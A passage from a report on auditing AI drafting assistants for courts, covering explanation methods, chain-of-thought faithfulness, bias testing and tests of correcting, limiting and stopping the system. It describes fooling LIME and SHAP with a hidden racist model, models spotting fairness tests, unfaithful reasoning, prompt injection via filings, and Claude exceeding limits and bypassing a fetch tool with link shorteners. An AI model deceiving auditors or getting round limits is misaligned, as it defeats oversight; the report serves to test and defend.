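A court can therefore meet its duty to give reasons even if its judgment does not faithfully explain why the system drafted what it did. Such a judgment would be little help to a claimant who suspects that her surname counted against her.

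### Readable models or tested results

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who later helped to reconstruct part of COMPAS, thinks courts should avoid the problem by using only models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a simple explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, the court could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

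Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as other models when the data are a table of meaningful entries. Her example is a short list of rules that predicts arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS did on the Florida data. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check the prediction in a minute and see that the list treats young men more harshly than young women.

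Others think that reviewable reasons and tests of outcomes are enough. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software can be easier to examine for bias than a person, because an investigator can change one input and see what happens. Nobody can directly observe a judge's reasoning either. Sympathy for the defendant swayed a group of American judges in an experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with a language model (*Judge AI*, 2026), but none of the judges mentioned it in their written reasons. The law has long tolerated such gaps, relying on appeal courts to review the reasons judges give.

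Rudin is right about scores, because a court has no good reason to buy a secret formula if a readable rule predicts missed hearings just as well. But no readable rule can turn a photograph and a bundle of emails into a judgment, so a court that wants a drafting assistant has to rely on testing. Testing protects the customer less well than a readable rule would, since a result across 200 files doesn't show what happened in her own. The court can still follow Rudin's advice for the parts of the task that the law fixes exactly. It should use ordinary code that anyone can read to count the days before a notice deadline and calculate the interest.

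### Explaining a score

When a system uses a readable formula, such as the missed-hearing score, the formula is the explanation. It shows exactly how the system reached 45% for the defendant with two missed hearings and a pending charge. It doesn't show whether a clerk recorded the missed hearings correctly, or whether pending charges partly reflect how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood.

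When the formula is secret or too complicated to follow, an auditor can estimate how much each input contributed. A method called LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, with some inputs changed at random.
2. Run the system on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real case.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results, and report its weights as the explanation.

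The sum describes only cases close to the real one, and it can be inaccurate even for those. Because the copies are random, a second run may also give different weights.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the baseline is a defendant with no missed hearings and no pending charge, whose probability is 12%. The two missed hearings add 24 points if added first and 28 if added after the charge, an average of 26. The charge adds 5 points if added first and 10 if added last, an average of 7. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 12% to 45%.

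That answer depends on the comparison. If the auditor had compared her with a defendant who also had a pending charge, the charge would have contributed nothing. Seven points also looks minor, but without the charge this defendant would fall below the court's 40% line for "high risk". She probably wants to know what put her in the high-risk band, and SHAP only shows how the score divides among the factors.

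A dishonest provider can fool both methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish real cases from randomly altered ones, which often look unrealistic, and attached it to a deliberately racist model. The system judged real defendants by race alone but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an altered case. The methods then often reported the harmless inputs as the important ones, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Even an honest system may behave oddly on unrealistic cases. For both reasons, an auditor should prefer altered files that could plausibly have come from a real litigant.

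Counterfactual explanations answer the defendant's question more directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without opening the system. The explanation is the smallest change to the case that would have produced a different result. To find it, a program searches for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the system's output for the altered case, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures how far the altered case, x′, is from the real one, x. The number λ sets how much the gap between f(x′) and y′ counts relative to that distance.

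Our defendant has at least two such explanations. Without the pending charge, her probability would be 35%, and with one missed hearing instead of two, it would be 29%. Both explanations are true, and either change would put her below the threshold. She should receive both, because a provider that reported only the missed hearing would be accurate but would hide the effect of the charge, which she might be about to get dismissed.

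An auditor can apply these ideas to the drafting assistant by removing one document at a time and checking whether the award changes. The main problem is that two documents may support the same fact. If the builder also admitted in an email that he had left a wall untiled, removing either the photograph or the email alone might change nothing. The auditor has to remove both to find out whether the evidence of the untiled wall matters. The auditor should also change the file and rerun the system rather than ask the model which change would have altered its draft. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models could not reliably produce minimal counterfactuals about their own answers.

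### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text accurately records how the model reached its answer, researchers plant a hint in a question, check whether the hint changes the answer, and then look for any mention of the hint in the chain of thought.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one test, they gave models several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned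 the source of the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test with six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

Later models do better on some versions of the test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

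Models acknowledged some kinds of hints much more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. A court file can easily contain a similar hint, such as an earlier draft decision in the same claim.

An auditor can't apply any of these percentages to a court's own system. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, and suggests that the gap may be due to more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgment. The overall rate also rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when a different automatic classifier judged the same cases.

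The reader of a draft usually sees even less than these figures suggest, because many products hide the chain of thought and display only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a keyword search and found the hint in the chain of thought but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of cases where the model followed it. In another 11.8%, the search found it in neither. The search would miss a paraphrase, so these figures are rough, but the difference is large enough that a court should include the chain of thought in the decision record if the provider can supply it. A passage in it that dwells on a claimant's nationality would give an auditor a good lead, though the absence of such a passage wouldn't show that nationality played no part.

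A legal draft normally names the authority that is supposed to govern the result. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the result depends on that authority. They kept the facts of a case the same but changed the legal question, and with it the governing authority. For example, they asked whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters had breached the right to private life, then whether the same conduct had breached the ban on torture. Seven open-weight models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed with the authority only 30% to 77% of the time.

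Some of those unchanged verdicts were correct, since the same facts may breach neither article. The researchers therefore also looked at cases where the right answers differed, so that a model following the authority would always change its verdict. On contracts, the models changed it in 50% to 67% of such cases. Each model was tested on only 12 of these cases, and the models were fairly small, so the numbers are rough. Replacing the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" also seldom changed the models' choice of holding. This is less worrying than it looks, because a good lawyer could also identify the holding from the surrounding text.

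To find out whether the law cited in a draft produced the result, the auditor has to change the law or the facts given to the system and see whether the result changes accordingly. Checking that every citation is real and relevant can't show this.

### Language models tested as judges

Researchers have run such tests on whole cases, with human judges for comparison. In 2016 Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. They also varied whether the defendant appeared remorseful or contemptuous, a difference they considered irrelevant to guilt. In a study first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times for each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant.

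GPT-4o followed the precedent significantly more often than chance would explain, and sympathy had no significant effect. The sharpest contrast came when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, and the judges upheld it 40% of the time. (The model worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it.)

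In one follow-up, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account. Sympathy still made no significant difference, but the effect of precedent disappeared. The model nevertheless cited precedent in 89% of its rationales, so an auditor who read only those rationales would have wrongly concluded that precedent was still deciding the cases.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap. In half the versions, a fixed rule required the law of the place of the accident, while in the other half a looser standard pointed to the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, whereas 61 federal judges had done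 so 52% of the time.

The judges may have been less wrong than that suggests. Posner and Saran doubt that the looser standard permits only one answer, and the judges applied the cap less often than the law seemed to require, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. The perfect score comes from 200 runs, 25 on each of eight versions of one case, so it is good evidence of consistency on that case but weak evidence about any other. An auditor who wants to learn about 12,000 claims therefore needs 200 different files.

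Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 scored 50%. It always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right every time under the looser standard and wrong every time under the fixed rule. That score looks like guessing, and only varying the facts revealed the pattern. A provider that replaces the underlying model could introduce a similar pattern without a judge noticing.

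Agreement with human judges is a weaker test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is useful evidence of consistency, but if all the judges punished one group too harshly, their average would contain the same bias, and a model could score well by copying it.

### The paired-file test on the drafting assistant

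The paired-file test applies this method to the court's own system. The auditor first chooses a fact and records whether the law makes it relevant. For the drafting assistant, the claimant's surname should not matter, but whether the claimant served notice in time should decide many claims. The auditor then draws closed files at random and copies each one, changing only that fact. A new surname must replace the old one everywhere, including in emails and scanned invoices, or the mismatch may affect the assistant's output.

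The auditor runs the two versions separately, on the same assistant that judges use, and mixes them with ordinary files. A test that a model can recognise may reveal little about how it treats real claimants. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models to rank job, loan and medical applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When the models saw the applications side by side, they ranked them equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of their answers.

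To measure rerun noise, the auditor also takes a separate random sample and runs each file twice without changes. Before any of this, the auditor defines a changed outcome, for example a different winner or an award that differs by more than €50. The invented results are:

| What differs between the two runs | Pairs with a changed outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 200 | 1.5% |
| The claimant's surname | 9 of 200 | 4.5% |
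| Whether the claimant served notice in time | 176 of 200 | 88% |

The gap between 3 and 9 could be due to bias or chance. If the surname made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 14% of such tests.

The direction of the changes is more informative. In 8 of the 9 pairs, the version with the foreign surname had the worse outcome. Without a surname effect, noise would be equally likely to hurt either group, so each change would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses can fall in 512 ways, and 20 of those give a split of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 in either direction, so the probability of such a split is 20/512, or about 4%. Statisticians call this an exact two-sided sign test. It also guards against mistaking the assistant's sensitivity to any small edit for a surname effect, because a general sensitivity wouldn't consistently hurt one group.

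The auditor may conclude that there is some evidence, though fragile, that foreign surnames lead to worse drafts. If one of the eight had gone the other way, the split would have been 7 to 2 and the probability about 18%. The number of facts tested also matters. If the auditor tests ten irrelevant facts and none has any effect, there is still roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one will look this suspicious. The report should therefore list every fact tested, including those that showed no effect.

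The size of the effect is even less certain. The draft with the foreign surname was worse in a net 7 of 200 pairs, or 3.5%, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.6% to 6.4%. If 3,000 claimants a year have foreign surnames, that range amounts to about 20 to 190 worse drafts a year.

None of the explanations in the nine pairs mentions the surname. If the effect is real, some of them are unfaithful, because they leave out something that changed the result. The auditor can't tell which ones, since noise alone would produce about three changes in 200 pairs. Running a single file repeatedly can help show whether the surname affects it. Suppose the auditor runs one of the nine files 20 more times with each surname, and the claimant wins in full 19 times with one and 8 times with the other. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large, so the reasons in that file's drafts leave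 out the surname's effect.

The notice result is much clearer. Whether notice was in time affects the assistant's output far more than noise could. This doesn't show that the assistant applies the rule correctly. A lawyer should check whether late notice hurt the claimant rather than the defendant, and whether the explanations in the 176 pairs that changed mention the late notice. The lawyer should also read the 24 pairs that didn't change. Some of those claims may have failed for another reason, such as the lack of a contract, in which case the same outcome was right both times. In the rest, the assistant missed a decisive fact.

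Published tests suggest that a surname effect of this size is plausible but far from certain. Arcuschin and colleagues used nearly the same method on seven models that screened job, loan and university applications. They found that some facts the models rarely gave as a reason shifted decisions by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Elsewhere, it described the same debts as too heavy for one applicant and acceptable for the other. All the gender and race effects they found favoured women and minorities, so an auditor should look for bias in both directions.

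Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models with 40,726 requests and found no effect of race that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but applicants listed first ranked slightly higher. This is a reason to test whether reversing the order of the two sides' documents changes the drafting assistant's award. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities to see what their test could detect. It detected large ones well but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. An auditor should do the same with a copy of the assistant that has a known bias, because a test that can't find a planted bias is poor evidence that a system has none.

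Changing one fact at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, simulated jurors with 20 language models and found that the match between a juror's and a defendant's background mattered more than other factors taken separately. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) changed single facts in a model trained on court records and found that changing race shifted its predictions by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. An average that small could still hide a large effect in a few cases. The drafting assistant might treat people with foreign surnames normally in most claims but badly in disputes over deposits, and 200 pairs are far too few to check each type of claim. The auditor should also compare the summaries, because a surname could affect which evidence the assistant includes even when the award stays the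 same.

To settle the surname question, the auditor needs a larger sample of files that were not among the first 200. An effect that is barely detectable in a small test is often smaller in reality, so it is sensible to plan for one half as large. If the true net effect is 1.75% and outcomes change in 3.75% of pairs, the auditor needs about 1,300 pairs for a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. The smallest of the three datasets that Arcuschin and colleagues used was about that size, with 1,336 applications. The test requires about 2,600 drafts, but a program can compare the outcomes, so lawyers need to read only the 50 or so pairs in which the outcome changes.

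## Testing whether people can correct, limit and stop the system

Finding a surname effect or a missing photograph only helps if someone at the court can change what the assistant does. The auditor should test this on the court's installation, using the accounts that judges and staff normally use. A stop button that works when the provider demonstrates it on its own premises may, at the court, be in an administrator's menu that nobody on duty can open.

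*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) requires a controllable system to show its state to the person controlling it, and to accept and carry out that person's instructions. A drafting assistant fails the first requirement if judges can't see which model version wrote a draft, and the second if a judge's correction changes the summary but not the award.

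| Power | Test | Evidence to keep | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Request tasks and actions outside the approved purpose | The requests, and the logs of the mail, filing and case systems | The limit exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions |
| Correct | Change a finding of fact in 100 test files | Drafts before and after, with the model version | The summary changes but the reasons or the order don't |
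| Refuse | Discard drafts and decide without them | Clicks, minutes, and any report that results | Refusing takes far longer than accepting, or a manager hears of it |
| Stop | Order a halt with claims at every stage | Times of the order and the last output, and where each claim ended up | New drafts stop, but old ones stay in the queues |
| Fall back | Decide a day's list without the assistant | Claims finished, hours spent and claims left over | Staff lack the templates or the practice |

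The first four tests should use closed or invented case files. The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations forbid courts from using the output of pre-deployment tests in real decisions, and that is a good rule for later tests too.

### Limits on tasks and actions

Regulation 11 of the Indian draft requires separate approval, with recorded reasons, for any use of an AI system outside its approved purpose. The invented court has approved the drafting assistant for money claims that judges decide from documents. The auditor submits, say, 50 requests outside that purpose, such as drafting an eviction order or rating a witness's honesty. Each request needs several wordings, because a model that declines one may accept another. The auditor also submits 50 ordinary money claims, because judges can't use the tool for its approved purpose if it declines those.

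The most reliable limits don't depend on the model. If the case system sends the assistant only files with the code for money claims, an eviction file never reaches it. Telling the model not to handle evictions is less reliable, because it will probably comply only most of the time. The auditor should also count how many files of each kind appear in last month's logs, because judges who like a tool tend to find new uses for it.

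The assistant needs permission to read the case file and save a draft. It doesn't need to email a party, file an order or change the court's register, so its account shouldn't allow those actions. The auditor tests this on a copy of the installation with a dummy mail server, asking the assistant to do each of the forbidden actions and then checking the server's log. The assistant's reply is poor evidence, because a language model's output can falsely state that an email was sent. If the court lets a tool send routine notices, a person should approve each one after seeing the exact text and recipient.

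Recent evidence supports removing permissions instead of relying on instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model, Claude, exceeded its limits by submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

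These cases show why an auditor should try to exceed a limit and not just read the settings. For example, a list of blocked web addresses might look complete but miss a shortened link that leads to a blocked page. The cases involved models with access to websites or servers, so they don't provide a failure rate for an assistant that can only read a file and save text.

### Instructions hidden in filings

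A party may also try to control the assistant. The model receives the court's instructions and the parties' documents as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from text it should only summarise. A party could therefore put an instruction to the model in a filing, perhaps in a form that a judge wouldn't notice, and the draft might then favour that party. Engineers call this prompt injection. Courts are particularly exposed because they must accept documents from people with a strong interest in the result.

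Innocent text can have a similar effect. Suppose the customer in the bathroom claim wrote to the builder, "Please ignore my first letter." The model might leave the first letter out of the summary, but a judge would want to see both because a change in her account could matter.

The main check is to compare the text the software receives with the text a person sees. A program can make an image of each page, extract the visible words, and flag any text that the model received but the image doesn't show. The court should show flagged text to the judge instead of deleting it, because it is part of a party's filing. Both sides should have a chance to comment before the judge draws any conclusion from it. Tight permissions also help, because a hidden instruction can then affect only a draft.

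The auditor can plant harmless instructions in 60 closed files, such as a request to include a particular neutral word in the summary. If the word appears in none of the 60 drafts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the assistant follows instructions of this kind less than about 5% of the time. But a determined litigant can choose wording that the auditor never tried, so this result is weak reassurance, and the auditor should put more weight on whether the comparison program flagged all 60 files.

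### Correcting a finding of fact

To test whether people can correct the system, the auditor draws 100 closed files, and a lawyer chooses one finding in each that affects the reasons or the result. The lawyer lists the passages that should change if that finding is corrected. A tester then enters the correction on the screen that judges use, and the lawyer checks the new draft against the list.

In the worked example, the assistant carries through 91 of the 100 corrections. The other nine drafts contain reasons that contradict the corrected fact. The court required at least 95, so the assistant fails. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 84% to 96%, and a system with a true rate of 95% would score 91 or lower about 6% of the time. So the assistant may be slightly better than its score, but the court fixed the pass mark in advance so that nobody could use this argument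 afterwards.

The failures aren't spread evenly (all these figures are invented):

| What the tester corrected | Corrections | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| An amount or a date | 40 | 1 |
| Whether a party paid or gave notice | 30 | 2 |
| Evidence missing from the summary | 30 | 6 |

If the nine failures were spread by chance, six or more would fall in the last row only about 2% of the time. The auditor noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs further investigation before it can count as a finding. The software may be searching the draft for the old amount or date and rewriting the sentences around it, which would not work when a judge restores a document because there is no old figure to search for.

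In the bathroom claim, one of the six, the tester adds the photograph to the summary. The assistant lowers the award from €1,800 to €1,500 but keeps the statement in its reasons that nothing supports the customer's complaint. If a judge signed that draft, the builder would have a good ground of appeal.

In the earlier example, judges notice and restore about 180 omitted documents a year. At a failure rate of 6 in 30, about 36 of the drafts would contradict the restored evidence, though the sample is so small that the true number could be from 14 to 70. In each of these cases the judge has caught the assistant's error, but she must reread the whole draft to check that the correction worked.

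A correction can also change too much. Some software rewrites the whole draft after each correction and discards the judge's other edits. To test for this, the auditor should correct an irrelevant detail, such as the spelling of a street, in another 50 files. The judge's earlier edits should survive, and awards should change no more often than they do when the software is rerun on unchanged files. The provider should then repair the fault, and the auditor should test the repair on 100 new files, because success on the nine old ones could mean only that the provider had fixed those nine.

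Correcting one draft doesn't fix the fault in the assistant that caused the error. The auditor should report a known fault through the ordinary channel and measure how long the repair takes to reach judges. At 60 claims a day and a 3% omission rate, every ten working days of delay produce about 18 more incomplete summaries.

### Refusing a draft

Under the AI Act's wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people overseeing the system must be able to reject a draft and also to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. A judge who wants to form her own view of the bathroom claim before seeing a proposed award needs to be able to open the file without the draft. If the draft appears automatically, she can't avoid seeing it, even if she then rejects it.

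ISO/IEC defines the cost of control as the resources an intervention uses, including time, and its external effects. The auditor can measure this by accepting 20 test drafts, discarding another 20, and counting the clicks and minutes. If accepting takes one click but discarding takes four screens, a compulsory explanation and ten minutes of retyping the parties' details, the system should instead respond to a discarded draft by giving the judge a judgment that is blank except for the names, the claim number and links to the evidence.

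The court's workload targets may be the biggest obstacle to rejecting drafts. In the earlier example, a claim takes 30 minutes with the assistant and 90 without, so a judge who discards three drafts in a day needs three more hours. If the court still expects six decisions from her, she has to make up those hours in her own time. The auditor should ask for the targets and for any report that lists rejected drafts by judge.

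India's draft leaves some doubt about who may reject an AI output. Regulation 40 gives the officer who supervises the system "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" an output, and that officer may be a court official instead of the judge hearing the case. To reject an output, the judge would then have to rely on regulation 20, which makes AI output on questions of adjudication advisory. Regulation 39 also requires the supervising officer to immediately report any error with potential legal consequences. If the judge is that officer, she may have to report a faulty draft upward when she discards it. The court needs to learn about errors, but it should let her report them without recording who rejected the draft.

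Easy refusal doesn't show that judges refuse when they should, which needs a separate test.

### Stopping the assistant

Article 14 requires a stop button that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and classes uncertain states as unsafe. By that definition, a queue of drafts is unsafe if nobody knows which ones a fault has affected, even when the assistant is off.

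For the rehearsal, the auditor prepares 40 test claims, ten at each of four stages: not started, being drafted by the assistant, waiting for a judge, and open on a judge's screen. Someone on duty that day then orders the halt without help from the provider. Claims that haven't been started should move to a manual list. Half-written drafts should disappear, because a judge could mistake one for a finished draft. Waiting drafts should stay locked until someone clears them, and judges with a draft open should see a warning but keep their own edits.

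Suppose the last new draft appears four minutes after the order, because the provider's servers had already accepted several jobs. Of the 40 claims, 38 are where they should be, but the other two have left the assistant's list without reaching the manual one. In live use, the parties to those two claims would be waiting for decisions that nobody was working on. The assistant fails the test because the court required every waiting claim to reach a judge.

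The four minutes don't include the time before someone gives the order, which can be much longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. A court should time how long staff take to notice a problem, decide what to do and halt the system.

Taking four minutes to halt the drafting assistant does little harm, because the court handles only 60 claims a day and a judge has to sign each decision. But a fault that nobody notices for 15 working days could affect 900 decisions. The rehearsal should therefore include searching the court's records for every decision that a particular model version helped to draft.

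The stop command can fail too. ISO/IEC calls a system out of control when it can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because of a communication failure. The auditor should repeat the rehearsal with the administrator's console disconnected to see whether staff can stop the assistant another way, such as by blocking its access to the case system.

At least two named people should be able to order the system stopped, so that the court can still stop it when one of them is away. The Supreme Court of India's draft doesn't clearly give anyone the power to stop a system immediately. The AI Committee can suspend a system after an inquiry into a prohibited use, but the committee only has to meet once every three months. The AI Secretariat, its permanent staff, must begin remedial measures "without delay" after a report of an error. Those measures could include switching the system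 off, and the final version should say so.

### Running a day's list without it

Regulation 42 of the Indian draft requires every High Court to have a fallback procedure and to test it periodically. When a system fails or a court suspends it, the AI Secretariat must activate the procedure and notify the AI Committee within 24 hours. The draft doesn't set a maximum interval between tests. It also accepts "manual or alternative means", so a court could plan to switch to another AI tool. That plan would fail if the problem was in a model that both tools used.

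The court can run this test on real claims because the judges decide them without the assistant. The ten judges receive the usual 60 claims that day. Each judge can spare six hours and needs 90 minutes per claim, so the court decides 40 claims and leaves 20 waiting. A ten-day outage would leave 200 waiting. Once the assistant was running again, the judges could handle 120 claims a day in the same six hours. With 60 new claims still arriving each day, they would clear the backlog in under four days.

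The court could therefore cope with a ten-day outage, provided the judges can postpone other work and the fallback procedure sets out which claims go first. But the 90 minutes per claim is an assumption that the test may disprove. If claims take two hours, each judge finishes three a day and the backlog grows by 30 claims a day.

The test should include judges who joined the court after it began using the assistant, since they may never have written a small-claims judgment without it. Staff may also find that the templates are out of date, or that only the assistant can produce an index of the file. To check whether the court could replace the provider, staff should try to open 100 exported decision records without the provider's software.

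### Model updates that nobody announces

These results apply only to the version of the assistant that was tested, and the provider may change the model without telling the court. The version name in the decision record may stay the same after a change, because some providers offer a general name that always points to their newest model.

The contract can require notice of changes, but the court should also be able to detect them itself. Each night, a program can run a standing test set of 200 closed files through the system and compare each outcome with the usual one for that file. Suppose about three outcomes normally differ because of random variation between runs, and the court sets an alarm at nine. Over 200 nights, chance alone would set off the alarm less than once on average. An update that raised the average number of differences to 20 would almost certainly set off the alarm on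 the first night, but one that raised it to eight would have only about a 40% chance of doing so that night.

Summaries can get worse while awards stay the same, so the program should also compare which documents each summary mentions. If the provider supplies the model's internal scores, the court can record the probabilities for a few fixed inputs. If these shift by more than rounding normally causes, the court has good reason to ask the provider what has changed.

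The auditor should also check whether the court can block an update and undo one. With the provider's help, the auditor prepares a harmless update that adds a test word to the foot of every draft, and the provider tries to install it without the court's approval. No judge should see the word. The court then approves the update, confirms that the word appears, and asks staff to restore the previous version. If the provider has deleted that version, the court can't undo a bad update, and it may have to switch the assistant off and go back to spending 90 minutes on each claim until the provider repairs it.

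## Testing whether the judge really decides

A judge can have full power to correct, refuse or stop a system and still sign whatever it drafts. In the ARIHQ case, invented authorities exposed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when the text contains no glaring error. The draft in the bathroom claim contains no such error.

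Automation bias can lead a judge to follow a wrong output despite having the evidence against it in front of her, or not to look for a problem because the system gave no warning. Anchoring is a related tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, even after deciding to change it. A judge who would have awarded €1,400 on her own might cut a proposed €1,800 to €1,600. Although she corrected the draft, it still cost the customer €200. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring influenced their decisions.

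### What signatures, logs and override rates leave open

Editing logs are slightly better evidence than a signature, which a judge can add without opening the file. If the log shows that nobody opened the attachments before the judge signed, she almost certainly didn't see the photograph. But opening an attachment doesn't prove that she thought about it, and she may change the wording 30 times without changing the reasoning.

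Reading time is also hard to interpret. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking a debt claim without AI, although the files average about 55 pages. A court that found its judges spending four minutes on each AI draft might blame the software, even if they had spent no longer on each case before using it.

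Override rates, meaning how often people depart from the system's output, vary widely. Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). This suggests that officials leave the decision to the tool, especially as only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. But a second person must validate any change to a rating, so some officials may agree with the tool to save effort. The rate also doesn't show how often officials would have reached the same rating on their own.

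### Risk scores in Dane County and Virginia

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides that comparison. At a first hearing there, a judge either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which needs no deposit. Researchers supplied a risk assessment, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. Imai and colleagues published an analysis in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses slightly updated data on 1,891 cases.

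| Judge's decision | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, though the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, though the PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases even when they hadn't seen it. Showing it to them raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that judges followed the PSA three-quarters of the time.

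The PSA didn't make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. Nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done on a signature bond, but random allocation makes it possible to test accuracy without knowing this. The two groups of defendants were alike, and judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases in both. If the PSA had helped judges identify the people likely to miss court or reoffend, fewer of those given signature bonds would have missed court or reoffended in the group with the PSA than in the group without it.

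Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. The judges' departures from it were therefore useful on the whole. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, also reports that the lack of an effect held across gender and race.

Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia after the state introduced a risk tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted whether judges were more lenient than the tool advised, while black offenders received longer sentences relative to its advice. Judges also relied on the tool less over time, rather than growing more dependent on it. A simulation suggested that following the tool's advice would have reduced imprisonment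 and slightly increased reoffending.

This study did not use random allocation, so the racial gap could partly reflect facts that judges knew but the data did not include. The gap is still a good reason to check who benefits when judges override a system. A judge who rejects many drafts is clearly exercising judgment, but may be doing so unfairly.

The reasons for overrides matter too. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who set bail with a risk tool and found that a minority did better than its recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those judges were stricter when the charge was violent or the circumstances were aggravated. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an address was a weak predictor of risk.

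Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. That is fair for risk scores in American courts, but it doesn't settle whether judges rely too much on drafts. A judge who is given a score still has to consider the file, whereas a finished draft can take the place of reading it.

### Withholding drafts at random

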